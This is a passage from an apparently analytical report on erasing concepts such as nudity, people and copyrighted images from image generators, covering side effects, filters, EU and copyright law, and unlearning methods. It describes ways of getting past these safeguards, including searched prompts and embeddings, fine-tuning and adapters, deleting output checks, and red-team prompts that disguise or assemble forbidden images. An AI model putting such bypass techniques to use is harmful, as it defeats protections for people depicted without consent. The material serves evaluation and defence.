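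Saha and colleagues compared two ways of erasing an object and its 63 variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one at a time suppressed the object better than erasing them all together. The comparison measured how often the target came back, so a developer would also need to measure whether erasing them one at a time did more damage.

### How edited models draw people

Filtering sexual images out of the training data can make a generator draw fewer women, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2. Erasing nudity from a trained model might have a similar effect, since it changes how the model draws bodies. *Erasure or Erosion?* rewrote prompts to remove the nudity and found that some erasure methods still made pictures of people worse, but its scores don't separate women from men.

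Wei and colleagues did test for gender and ethnic bias. They generated pictures from sets of prompts that differed only in the person, such as "a person", "a man" and "a woman" walking down a street with an umbrella. Their gender score is

bias = similarity(person, man) − similarity(person, woman)

A positive score means pictures of an unspecified person look more like the pictures of men. For ethnicity, they made the same comparison with pictures of White, Black and Asian people.

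The paper reports that ESD consistently increases both gender and racial bias, but its figures support this only for gender. With similarity measured by CLIP, erasing unsafe content with ESD raised the gender score from 0.005 to 0.007. The score for White over Black people fell from 0.031 to 0.024, and the score for White over Asian people stayed at 0.021. Even the increase in gender bias depends on the measure, since the gender score fell from 0.051 to 0.046 with SSIM, which compares the structure of images.

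These results are weak evidence that erasure changes how a model represents different groups. The gender test used only 15 sets of prompts, and similarity scores don't show how many women the model draws, what they wear or whether their bodies are distorted. For one prompt about two people riding an elephant, ESD's pictures did look more masculine after the researchers erased "cat", so there may be visible changes even when average scores are small. A more direct test of nudity erasure would have people count and describe the men and women in pictures from the same neutral prompts before and after the edit.

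### Methods designed to limit the damage

The simplest protection is a list of concepts to keep. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals such as tigers and panthers to the list, pictures of those animals improved but didn't return to their original quality. As they added more similar animals, the model gradually started generating cats again. Cheng and colleagues object that developers can't easily find all the damage and so can't list everything that needs protection.

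Choosing a better replacement avoids some of the damage. The method in *SELECT* asks a language model for siblings of the target, then filters them by how well they fit the contexts in which the target usually appears. It uses one sibling as the replacement and puts the others on the keep list. Zhang and colleagues compared types of replacement with a score that rewards suppression only up to a set threshold and subtracts for damage, so suppression beyond the threshold can't offset damage. Siblings scored best on average. The researchers also report that their full method suppresses targets better than fixed, general replacements do.

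Amara and colleagues had less success with replacements. They tried "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, but the models still generated retained concepts poorly. Both replacements are broader categories that include the target, not siblings of it, so the result doesn't contradict *SELECT*. However, a keep list of siblings could let the target return, as tigers and panthers let cats return.

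For nudity, the natural replacement is the same person with clothes on. Kim and colleagues build pairs of images to teach this. Stable Diffusion generates a nude picture, an image-editing model adds clothes, and an automatic check discards pairs in which too much else has changed. Training then uses a version of ESD's formula,

target = safe − η × (unsafe − safe)

where "safe" and "unsafe" are the original model's predictions for the two versions. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 for the nude version, 0.4 for the clothed version and 0.2 without a prompt. With η = 1, ESD's target would be −0.1, on the far side of the unprompted prediction. The paired target is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which keeps most of what the two versions have in common.

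The method also limits how far the weights can change direction, because larger changes went with greater distortion of the scene. Kim and colleagues report that it balances erasure and quality better overall than the methods they compared it with, and human ratings support this. The method takes extra preparation, because developers need a generator that can draw each kind of target, a classifier that recognises it and an editor that can remove it cleanly. For illegal images of children, a developer couldn't lawfully make the unsafe half of the pairs.

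Cheng and colleagues erase a concept by reducing the mutual information between a picture and the concept's name. Their method needs no keep list or paired images. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, they report effective erasure and good image quality for other concepts. But the benchmark's prompts each combine one object with one style, so they don't test counting, placement or pairs of objects, where *Erasure or Erosion?* found some of the largest losses.

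The developers of these three methods ran their own tests. *Erasure or Erosion?* independently tests some other methods that try to limit damage. ResAlign, whose training penalises changes to its output on harmless prompts, removed all the nudity in both settings, but on the rewritten prompts the safety setting lost 41.4 per cent and the quality setting only 11.4 per cent. The safety setting therefore had no advantage in removing nudity on those 200 prompts, though it might have one against hostile prompts or further training. ACE kept its average score on the eight skills but lost 14.7 per cent on the rewritten prompts, which are the harmless requests closest to the content it had erased.

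## Judging whether the model is safer

Erasing nudity can make a model worse at drawing clothed people, so a developer needs to know how much harm the erasure prevents. That depends heavily on who is using the model. The same edited model may protect people well in a hosted service, where the operator can check every prompt and picture, but hardly at all once someone has downloaded the weights.

### Ordinary users of a hosted service

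Suppose a hosted service receives 10,000 requests for sexual pictures of real people. Its edited model has a residual rate of 4 per cent, so it produces 400 of them. An output filter then checks every picture and misses 5 per cent of the harmful ones, so 20 reach users. If the original model would have complied with 90 per cent of the requests, the possible combinations compare like this:

| Safeguards | Harmful pictures that reach users |
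|---|---|
| None | 9,000 |
| Output filter only | 450 |
| Erasure only | 400 |
| Both | 20 |

The rates in this illustration are invented, and it assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, so that the filter misses the same share of the edited model's pictures as of any others. That may be too optimistic, because automatic classifiers can be less reliable on edited models' pictures, as Wei and colleagues found with objects. If the filter missed 30 per cent of the 400 pictures, 120 would get through. Some of them might be badly distorted, but an imperfect picture can still humiliate someone.

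An operator's control over a hosted model helps only if the operator uses it. In December 2025, users of the social network X got Grok, a hosted AI system, to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

### Users who keep trying

The calculation above counts each request once, but a determined user can try again. If every attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

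1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87 per cent. This applies to someone who can retry freely, with no filter and no one watching. With the output filter in place, each attempt succeeds with a probability of only 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, and 50 tries give a 10 per cent chance. The user would need about 1,000 tries to reach 87 per cent.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. A rate of 4 per cent could mean that every prompt works occasionally, or that a few prompts work nearly every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a prompt that fails achieves nothing, but a user who varies the wording will eventually find one that works and can then reuse it.

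A determined user can also search for better prompts. The erasure method UCE had a residual rate of 4.4 per cent on ordinary prompts in the tests by Lu and colleagues, 26.8 per cent when a program searched for text that a user could type, and 71.2 per cent when it searched for an embedding. Those tests covered objects, styles and other concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the rates for sexual images of real people could be quite different. Used as an illustration, with the same filter as before and independent attempts, they give:

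| Access and method | Chance per try | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 10% |
| Hosted service, prompts found by search | 1.3% | 49% |
| Own copy, ordinary prompts | 4.4% | 89% |
| Own copy, embeddings found by search | 71% | Almost 100% |

This kind of search normally requires access to the model. But if the hosted service runs an open-weight model, an attacker can run the search on their own copy and enter the result into the service.

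The operator can respond by closing an account once the filter has caught, say, three harmful pictures. The filter has a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, so a user who keeps trying has a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of receiving a harmful picture before the account closes. Erasure makes the user wait longer, since only one attempt in 25 produces a harmful picture, but this residual rate doesn't change the 14 per cent chance. The final odds depend on the filter and on how easily the user can open another account.

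### People who hold the weights

Someone with their own copy of a model has no account that can be suspended and can switch off any filter. They can also change the model, for example by replacing an edited text encoder with the original or fine-tuning on the missing content. Even harmless training may bring that content back through concept resurgence.

Many people don't have to do the training themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 model variants made to depict identifiable people, which anyone could download from the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual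 AI Models of Real People*.

Erasure also makes little difference to someone who can use another model instead. Many people still have old versions of Stable Diffusion on their computers, trained on images linked in LAION-5B before anyone removed the links to illegal ones. A developer who erases nudity from a new model denies such a person only the new model's improvements, such as more realistic skin or closer resemblance to a photograph. Erasure may still be worth doing, because realism is part of the harm, but comparing the new model before and after erasure greatly overstates the benefit.

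Erasure has a better chance of stopping people who use an open-weight model through a website that someone else has built. Like customers of a hosted service, they can't change the weights. But the site may have no filters, which leaves only the protection that the original developer built into the weights.

### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated tools of this kind in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", free demonstrations that let people run a model in their browser. The company's policy forbids sexual content made without consent.

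The researchers first looked for filters. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 kinds of generation task, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. This method could miss safeguards outside the Space's own code, such as those in an external service it calls.

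They then tested the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces, giving each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, undisguised request to undress her. Seven of the models complied.

One picture and one prompt can't give a reliable success rate for any of the models, but they do show that most of these popular tools would do this without any effort from the user. The researchers didn't compare models with and without erasure, so the study doesn't test its effect. The two models that didn't comply might have had better safeguards or just been worse at following instructions.

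The researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used another AI model to sort the requests and checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The model classed 73 per cent of the requests, or roughly 790, as sexual. Of those, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of the people targeted were women. About 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, or around 50, targeted a minor.

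The true share could be below 73 per cent, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call that figure a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. People who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again, and if those with sexual requests were more persistent, their requests would be overrepresented. The figure also counts requests, not people, and comes from a few Spaces in a single week. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Even a much lower share would mean that people regularly bring sexual requests to ordinary editing tools.

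That is a good reason to build protection into models that other people will deploy. Many of these users had picked a general-purpose tool that was free and easy to find, which suggests that at least some wouldn't bother to fine-tune a model. We don't know how many would give up if the popular tools blocked their requests, and the value of erasure depends heavily on that number.

### Why an uploaded photograph weakens erasure

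Many erasure methods were built around text prompts. UCE changes only how words enter the denoiser, and ESD trains on partly finished pictures that the model generates from a prompt. But a user can also upload a photograph of a person to edit. In a simple form of editing, the program compresses the photograph, adds noise and has the denoiser finish the picture. The denoiser then starts from a rough version of the person, unless the noise has wiped out the photograph. Models built for editing can instead receive the photograph as an extra input throughout the process. Changing the matrices that handle words does not block either input.

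How much this matters depends on the target. If a developer has erased a particular person, a photograph defeats the erasure almost completely, because it supplies the face and the model doesn't need to have learned it. Erasing a list of celebrities wouldn't cover most victims anyway, since recognisable people made up only 3.6 per cent of the requests Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded.

Erasing nudity should hold up better. A photograph of a clothed person doesn't show the body underneath, so the model has to invent it, and a model that couldn't draw nude bodies would fail whatever photograph it was given. But the photograph does supply the pose, proportions and skin tone, so the prompt needn't describe them. A method that mainly weakens the model's response to certain words then has fewer words to act on.

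The probes that gave edited models a partly drawn picture support the same conclusion, since UCE's model completed the target far more often than it drew the target from an ordinary prompt. Those probes probably overstate the problem for nudity, because the partial picture already contained traces of the target, and a photograph of a clothed person doesn't. A fairer test would give the original and edited models the same AI-generated photographs of clothed adults and the same instructions, then compare how often each model undressed the person.

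A developer can also use photographs to erase a concept. Kim and colleagues train the model on paired nude and clothed versions of the same picture, which is closer to what an editing tool does than training on the word "nudity" alone.

### What Black Forest Labs does with FLUX

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, describes its safeguards in some detail in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Its founders include several of Stable Diffusion's developers. Before training, the company filters out several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known child sexual abuse material. After training, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both for text prompts and for uploaded pictures. This amounts to concept erasure, although the company doesn't call it that or say which method it uses.

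Other safeguards apply after release. On its hosted services, Black Forest Labs runs filters, adds data that identifies pictures as AI-generated, and reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It supplies filters with its open-weight models, and the licences for the most capable ones require people to use filters. The *FLUX.2-klein-9B License*, for example, permits use of that model only with measures such as content filtering. The company also asks websites to take down misused versions of its models.

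Before releasing the FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack them with about 3,800 prompts. Some were direct requests for forbidden content. Others placed the request in a harmless context, scrambled the words or were meant to assemble an illegal picture from permitted parts. The tests with uploaded pictures included attempts to undress people, make them look younger or merge several people into one scene. Human labellers judged the results.

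Black Forest Labs reports that fine-tuning cut successful attacks by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models also had fewer than a tenth as many successful attacks as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

These results are more relevant to current products than tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they cover photographs as well as text. But the company reports each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A 98 per cent reduction could mean a rate of 1 per cent against Hunyuan's 50, or 0.1 per cent against Hunyuan's 5. Someone who can retry freely would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries at the 1 per cent rate, but only a 5 per cent chance at the 0.1 per cent rate.

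The company also chose the tester and published the results itself, and it doesn't report what else the fine-tuning changed. It points out that the models still rank among the best for general performance, but such rankings can miss damage to particular concepts, as FID does.

The evaluation's main gap is resistance to fine-tuning and adapters, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges it couldn't measure directly. The company expects attackers to need more skill, data and computing power than with other models, and relies on sharing sites to remove harmful adapters. That expectation is reasonable for a model that has seen little nudity in training, since fine-tuning would have to teach it more. But experiments on older models have repeatedly found that erasures that look strong before fine-tuning can fail afterwards, and the 5,000 models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face suggest that sharing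 sites may not moderate reliably.

The two smallest FLUX.2 models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters. The company says its small models, which people are most likely to run at home, had the fewest successful attacks. Making these models the most resistant is the right priority, because a developer has the least control over copies run at home.

The results also cover only FLUX.2. FLUX 3 went on the EU market on 16 July 2026, according to a training-data summary from Black Forest Labs (2026).

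OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, and Stability AI did the same for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The original Stable Diffusion came with an output checker for sexual images. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that few Spaces checked their output, and most of those that did used this checker.

### Erasure compared with filters

A prompt filter reads the request before the model runs. It takes little compute, and the operator can add a new term the day users invent it. But it misses requests in unfamiliar wording, and a filter that reads only text can't tell whether an uploaded photograph shows an adult or a child. It can also block harmless prompts, such as a question about a nude by Titian.

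An output filter examines the finished picture, so it doesn't matter how the user worded the prompt. This makes it a good complement to erasure, which often fails on unusual prompts. Its weakness is the accuracy of its classifier. For example, the best child detector in the tests by Creţu and colleagues wrongly flagged pictures of adults so often that a service relying on it would block an enormous number of harmless images.

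Even a much better filter produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the 10,000 harmful requests in the earlier example are part of a million, and the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990,000 pictures:

| | Without erasure | With erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures caught | 8,550 | 380 |
| Harmless pictures flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 46% | 4% |

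Erasure makes the service safer, but it also makes a flag much weaker evidence against the user. An operator that closed accounts after three flags would now punish many innocent people, especially frequent users. It would also have to check the prompts, which often show that a request was harmful even if the model failed to fulfil it.

Filters don't change what the model can generate, so they avoid the damage that erasure does to related concepts. If a filter makes too many mistakes, the operator can adjust or replace it without retraining anything. A developer of a hosted service who could use only one of these safeguards might therefore reasonably choose the filter, provided it was about as effective as erasure.

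With open weights, anyone who runs the code can delete the output check, which is only a few lines long in a typical Space. An erasure in the weights remains when someone copies the model or builds a website around it, until someone undoes it, deliberately or by accident. Erasure therefore protects against careless deployers much better than a filter does, but it doesn't protect against determined attackers.

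Erasure also has an advantage with illegal material, even on a hosted service, because if it works, the model never makes the image. An output filter can act only after the image is made, so the operator's computer briefly holds something that may be illegal to create or possess.

### What the law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans "nudification" systems. The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

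The rules for users are simple. A person or organisation that deploys a system may not use it for the purpose of making such material. For providers, the companies that put a system on the market, the ban applies in two situations. One is that the system's intended purpose is to make this material. The other is that all of the following are true:

- the system's design, training or abilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result;
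- producing it doesn't take significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The law doesn't require erasure. Its introductory text, which guides interpretation but doesn't impose duties, lists measures that safeguards "could include", among them data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. Concept erasure isn't on the list, but it resembles refusal training and the text doesn't rule it out. The same passage says that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Suppression therefore satisfies the law, and a provider doesn't have to show that its model has lost the ability to generate nudity.

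A provider must show that its safeguards work. Under the text, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, even against foreseeable attempts to bypass them. How often a model still produces such material from ordinary prompts would be weak evidence of that. Tests would also have to include disguised wording and, for editing tools, photographs. According to the introductory text, lawful uses of abuse material can include testing for compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. Researchers elsewhere have had to use substitutes such as pictures of children wearing glasses.

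The law sets no maximum failure rate. In the earlier example, 20 pictures from 10,000 harmful requests might count as a sufficient reduction. A 4 per cent rate is harder to defend in a model that people can run at home, because a user who tries 50 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful picture, which looks very much like a "reproducible" result.

It is also unclear what counts as significant technical modification. Fine-tuning a model on hundreds of pictures probably counts, and typing a cleverly worded prompt surely doesn't. Adding a ready-made adapter is hard to classify, because someone had to train it but the user only has to download it. If adapters count as significant modification, developers of open-weight models have little legal reason to make erasures withstand them.

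Before Parliament and the Council agreed the final text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The law goes some way towards this by requiring only reasonable safeguards and taking a model's release strategy into account when misuse has to be corrected. But providers can't ignore jailbreaks, because safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them.

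The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which may answer some of these questions.

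British and American law focuses more on the people who make and share the pictures. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes that sharing sexual images without consent is illegal in both countries. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including realistic AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. In Britain, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers sharing, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Both countries also prohibit realistic AI-generated sexual images of children.

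None of these British and American acts requires a developer to erase a concept from a model. A platform can meet its 48-hour duty by deleting the picture, even if the model that made it is unchanged.

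## Judging whether erasure satisfies copyright law

In January 2023 the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training image generators on its content without permission, and put the number of links involved at 12 million. Even if Stability AI had responded by erasing every Getty photograph from Stable Diffusion, it would have dealt with only part of the complaint. "Copyright erasure" runs together four questions:

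| Question | What erasure could change | What it couldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy works in order to train? | Perhaps how a court views the copying | The copying itself |
| Do the weights contain copies? | Whether they still do, if the method achieves removal | Versions that people have already downloaded |
| Do outputs reproduce a work or character? | How often this happens | Pictures that users have already made |
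| Do outputs imitate an artist's style? | How close the imitation is | Usually nothing, since copyright doesn't protect style |

### Copying pictures in order to train

A developer has to download a photograph to train on it, which makes a copy even if the model never reproduces the picture. Erasing the photograph from the model later doesn't undo that copying.

English courts haven't decided whether such copying is lawful. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty dropped this claim during the trial, accepting that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability AI didn't deny copying Getty's pictures, but its witnesses said the work ran on servers abroad. In a follow-up ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025),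 the judge dismissed the abandoned claims but had the order state how they ended, so that nobody could suggest the court had decided them. Getty has a separate case against the company in the United States.

In the United States, the dispute is usually about fair use. Courts weigh four factors when considering this defence, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training, apparently for the first time, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. The Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) reports that ROSS lost. It had trained a legal search tool on material built from headnotes, the short summaries of court decisions written by Thomson Reuters' editors. The court counted damage to a potential market for licensing training data among the harms, according to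 The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

ROSS's tool showed its users passages from court decisions, which anyone may copy. Its outputs therefore contained about as little protected material as a perfect erasure could leave, and ROSS still lost. A developer who erased a photographer's pictures after training would face the same difficulty, since erasing them wouldn't compensate her for the licence fee she might have charged. The comparison is limited because ROSS's tool wasn't generative and the court expressly distinguished the case from disputes over generative AI.

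Trial courts have been more favourable to developers of language models. The Legal 500 reports that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge accepted the fair use defence for training on legally obtained books, but not for the central library the company had built from pirated copies. Erasing the books from the model would not have removed them from that library. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), another judge found fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that large volumes of competing AI output could defeat the defence in a better-prepared case.

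Erasure may still have some influence on fair use. In a May 2025 pre-publication report, the US Copyright Office said that effective limits on a model's ability to output protected material can make the amount copied count less heavily against the developer. Courts don't have to follow the report, which treats such limits as one consideration among several.

In another US lawsuit over image generators, the photography company Evox alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt trained on at least 100,000 of its car pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

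### Memorised pictures and duplicates

Whether the weights contain copies depends partly on memorisation. In 2023 researchers extracted more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. They generated many pictures from each of a large number of training captions and flagged those that looked most like memorised images. The copies included photographs of identifiable people and trademarked logos. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" as a prompt, Stable Diffusion returned an almost exact copy of a photograph of her.

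Those copies were exceptions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has fewer parameters than its training collection has pictures (about two billion), so it can't hold recognisable copies of more than a small fraction of them. Pictures that occur many times in the training data are the most likely to be copied.

OpenAI found the same pattern in predecessors of DALL·E 2. It generated pictures for 50,000 prompts taken from the training data and inspected the closest matches by hand. A few hundred were true copies, almost all of them simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training set. One drawing of a clock, for instance, appeared there many times with the hands at different hours.

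The remedy was to keep one picture from each group of near-duplicates. Checking every possible pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the pictures into 1,024 clusters and compared only those in the same cluster. On a small sample, this found 85 per cent of duplicate pairs. Repeating it with five different clusterings found 97 per cent.

Removing the duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. People who compared pictures from two otherwise identical models slightly preferred those from the model trained on the smaller set. When OpenAI repeated its test with 50,000 prompts, it found no copies, even after comparing each output with the whole training set.

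This is strong evidence that duplicates cause much of the copying. The test found no copies in 50,000 pictures, which puts the true rate for such prompts below about 0.006 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A service that generated a million similar pictures a day could still produce up to 60 copies daily. The test also didn't include people searching for prompts that reproduce a particular picture.

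Removing duplicates makes infringing outputs less likely, but one copy of each work stays in the training set, so the developer has still copied the work to train on it.

### Finding a memorised picture in the weights

Several methods, known as pruning, try to remove a memorised photograph by setting to zero the few weights thought to store it. *Finding DoRI* (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pruning stopped the original prompts from producing the memorised pictures, but small changes to the prompts' embeddings brought them back.

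The researchers found other signs that a memorised picture has no single location. Embeddings that were far apart could produce the same picture, and they activated the network differently. Different pruning methods selected different weights for the same picture. Fine-tuning the model against the embeddings that brought pictures back gave more durable protection.

An embedding search can itself supply some of the information needed to recreate an erased concept, but this is a less convincing explanation for a recovered photograph. A small change to an existing embedding can hold little of a whole photograph's detail. Most of that detail probably came from the weights, so a developer who told a court that pruning had deleted the picture would be overstating what pruning did.

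### SISS, a method for unlearning training images

Data unlearning doesn't require the developer to find where the model stores a picture. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti et al., 2025) presents one such method, SISS (subtracted importance sampled scores), which is designed to approximate further training on everything except the unwanted images.

Suppose the training set has n images, of which k must go. The average error on the images to keep is

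n/(n − k) × average over all images − k/(n − k) × average over the unwanted images

For example, if the model's error is 0.2 on each of three images to keep and 0.6 on one to delete, its average error over all four is 0.3. The formula gives 4/3 × 0.3 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, the average error on the three images kept.

Calculating the two parts separately would take two runs of the denoiser per training step. SISS needs only one:

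1. It picks an image x from the dataset and an unwanted image a.
2. It chooses one of the two at random, taking a with probability λ, and adds noise to it. The result is m.
3. The denoiser predicts the noise in m once.
4. SISS compares that prediction with the noise m would contain if it had come from x, and with the noise it would contain if it had come from a.
5. It weights each error by how likely that image was to produce m, relative to the mixture of both.
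6. Training reduces the error for x and increases the error for a.

*Adaptive-lambda Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores in Machine Unlearning for DDPMs and VAEs* (2025), which proposes a version with an adjustable λ, compares the second step to tossing a coin. Tossing the coin selects unwanted images far more often than they occur in the dataset, and the weights correct for this.

For example, suppose a single value in the grid is 1 in x and 0 in a, and the noise level gives m = 0.8 × image + 0.6 × noise. If m is 0.8, the noise must have been either 0, with m coming from x, or 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, with m coming from a. With λ = 0.5, the weights are about 1.42 for x and 0.58 for a. Training therefore pulls the prediction towards 0 and pushes it away from 1.33. Whole pictures differ in thousands of values, so in practice one weight is usually close to 2 and the other close to 0.

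When k is small, the second part of the loss hardly counts. With one unwanted image in a thousand, its factor is 1/999. SISS therefore multiplies that part by 1 + s, where s is a positive number called the superfactor. The final loss is

n/(n − k) × weighted error for x − (1 + s) × k/(n − k) × weighted error for a

Alberti and colleagues prove that the version of SISS without a superfactor gives, on average, the same updates as training only on the images to keep. The superfactor breaks that equality because it trains the model to do badly on the deleted photograph, while retraining would only leave the photograph out. *ReTrack* (2025), which presents a rival method, objects that SISS depends on this biased push to work. The formula supports the objection, because without the push SISS would amount to ordinary further training on the other images.

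When λ is 0, SISS behaves like further training on the retained images, which forgets slowly. When λ is 1, it mostly increases the error on the unwanted images, which can damage the model. The developers use 0.5. They report that SISS gave the best available trade-offs between forgetting and picture quality on two image collections, CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) and MNIST (handwritten digits). On Stable Diffusion, it reduced memorisation for nearly 90 per cent of the prompts they tested. *PIU* (2026), a paper on erasing individual people from a face generator, builds on SISS partly because SISS had outperformed EraseDiff and other earlier methods on those benchmarks.

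Those figures come from the method's developers and mostly measure whether the model still generates a picture. They don't establish that the model matches one retrained without that picture, which is the standard for data unlearning.

SISS also needs the unwanted image and a set of others to train on. *Finding DoRI* applied it to 112 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised, but could not assemble the necessary sets for 9 of them, so these stayed in the model. The rest were treated one at a time, each with 35 updates of 16 examples, or 560 examples per picture.

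Treating one photograph this way is quick, but treating an agency's archive of 12 million would take 6.7 billion examples, about 15 times as many as the last stage of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The developer could group pictures to save computation, or treat only the few that the model has memorised. The second option would take far less computation, but it wouldn't help an owner who objects to the use of pictures the model hasn't memorised.

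### Whether the weights count as a copy

The High Court ruled on one copyright claim in the Getty case, rejecting it on 4 November 2025. Under British law, it can be unlawful to import or distribute an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because its developers had copied Getty's pictures to make it. The judge accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, but held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

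The court reached its second finding without having to weigh the evidence on memorisation, because both sides accepted that the model didn't store Getty's pictures. That finding wouldn't settle a case in which the claimant could show that a model reproduces a particular photograph almost exactly.

In such a case, the judge's reasoning could make removal valuable. She relied on a 2004 decision, *Sony v Ball*, about a memory chip that briefly held copied data. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. By the same logic, weights that contained a photograph might stop being an infringing copy once a developer had removed it. Suppression wouldn't achieve that, because the photograph would still be in the weights. Removal also wouldn't excuse what the developer had already distributed. No court has yet applied this argument to an erased model.

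The judge granted Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the point "novel and important". Law firms disagree about what the appeal will cover. Popple and Acton (2026) say it will not address whether Stable Diffusion stores copies, while Mills & Reeve expect a dispute over whether the High Court was right that the model contains no copies. Getty's concession at trial makes Popple and Acton's narrower reading more likely. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gave November 2026 as the hearing date, and a legal commentary of 23 November still described the appeal as current. The High Court's interpretation stands until the Court of Appeal rules.

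The Munich Regional Court reached a different result from the High Court a week later. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, it held on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models output them. It treated memorisation in the parameters as reproduction under copyright law. This was a first-instance ruling about text, and it doesn't bind British courts. If the same reasoning were applied to a memorised picture, the outcome would depend on whether erasure had removed the picture from the model or only suppressed it.

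According to the US Copyright Office's report, a model's weights may count as copies of a work if the model has retained or memorised a substantial amount of the work's protected expression. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in August 2024 let artists in California proceed with their claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains their works. The artists had pointed to research showing that such models can reproduce training images. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue.

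If weights can be copies, courts will need a test for when they stop being copies. A developer might show that a thousand ordinary prompts no longer produce a copyrighted photograph, and the copyright owner might reply that an altered embedding still does. The Munich court relied on simple prompts, which suggests that what ordinary users can retrieve matters most, but it didn't have to consider a model from which someone had tried to erase a work. A starting grid computed from the photograph would be poor evidence for the owner, because the grid can contain the photograph itself.

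How the developer distributes the model also matters. In case its interpretation was wrong, the High Court also found that people in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and that each download would have counted as importing it. Using DreamStudio, Stability AI's hosted service, involved no import because customers received only pictures from servers abroad. A developer worried about copies in the weights therefore has more reason to erase them from an open-weight model than from one it hosts abroad.

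### Outputs that show a work or a character

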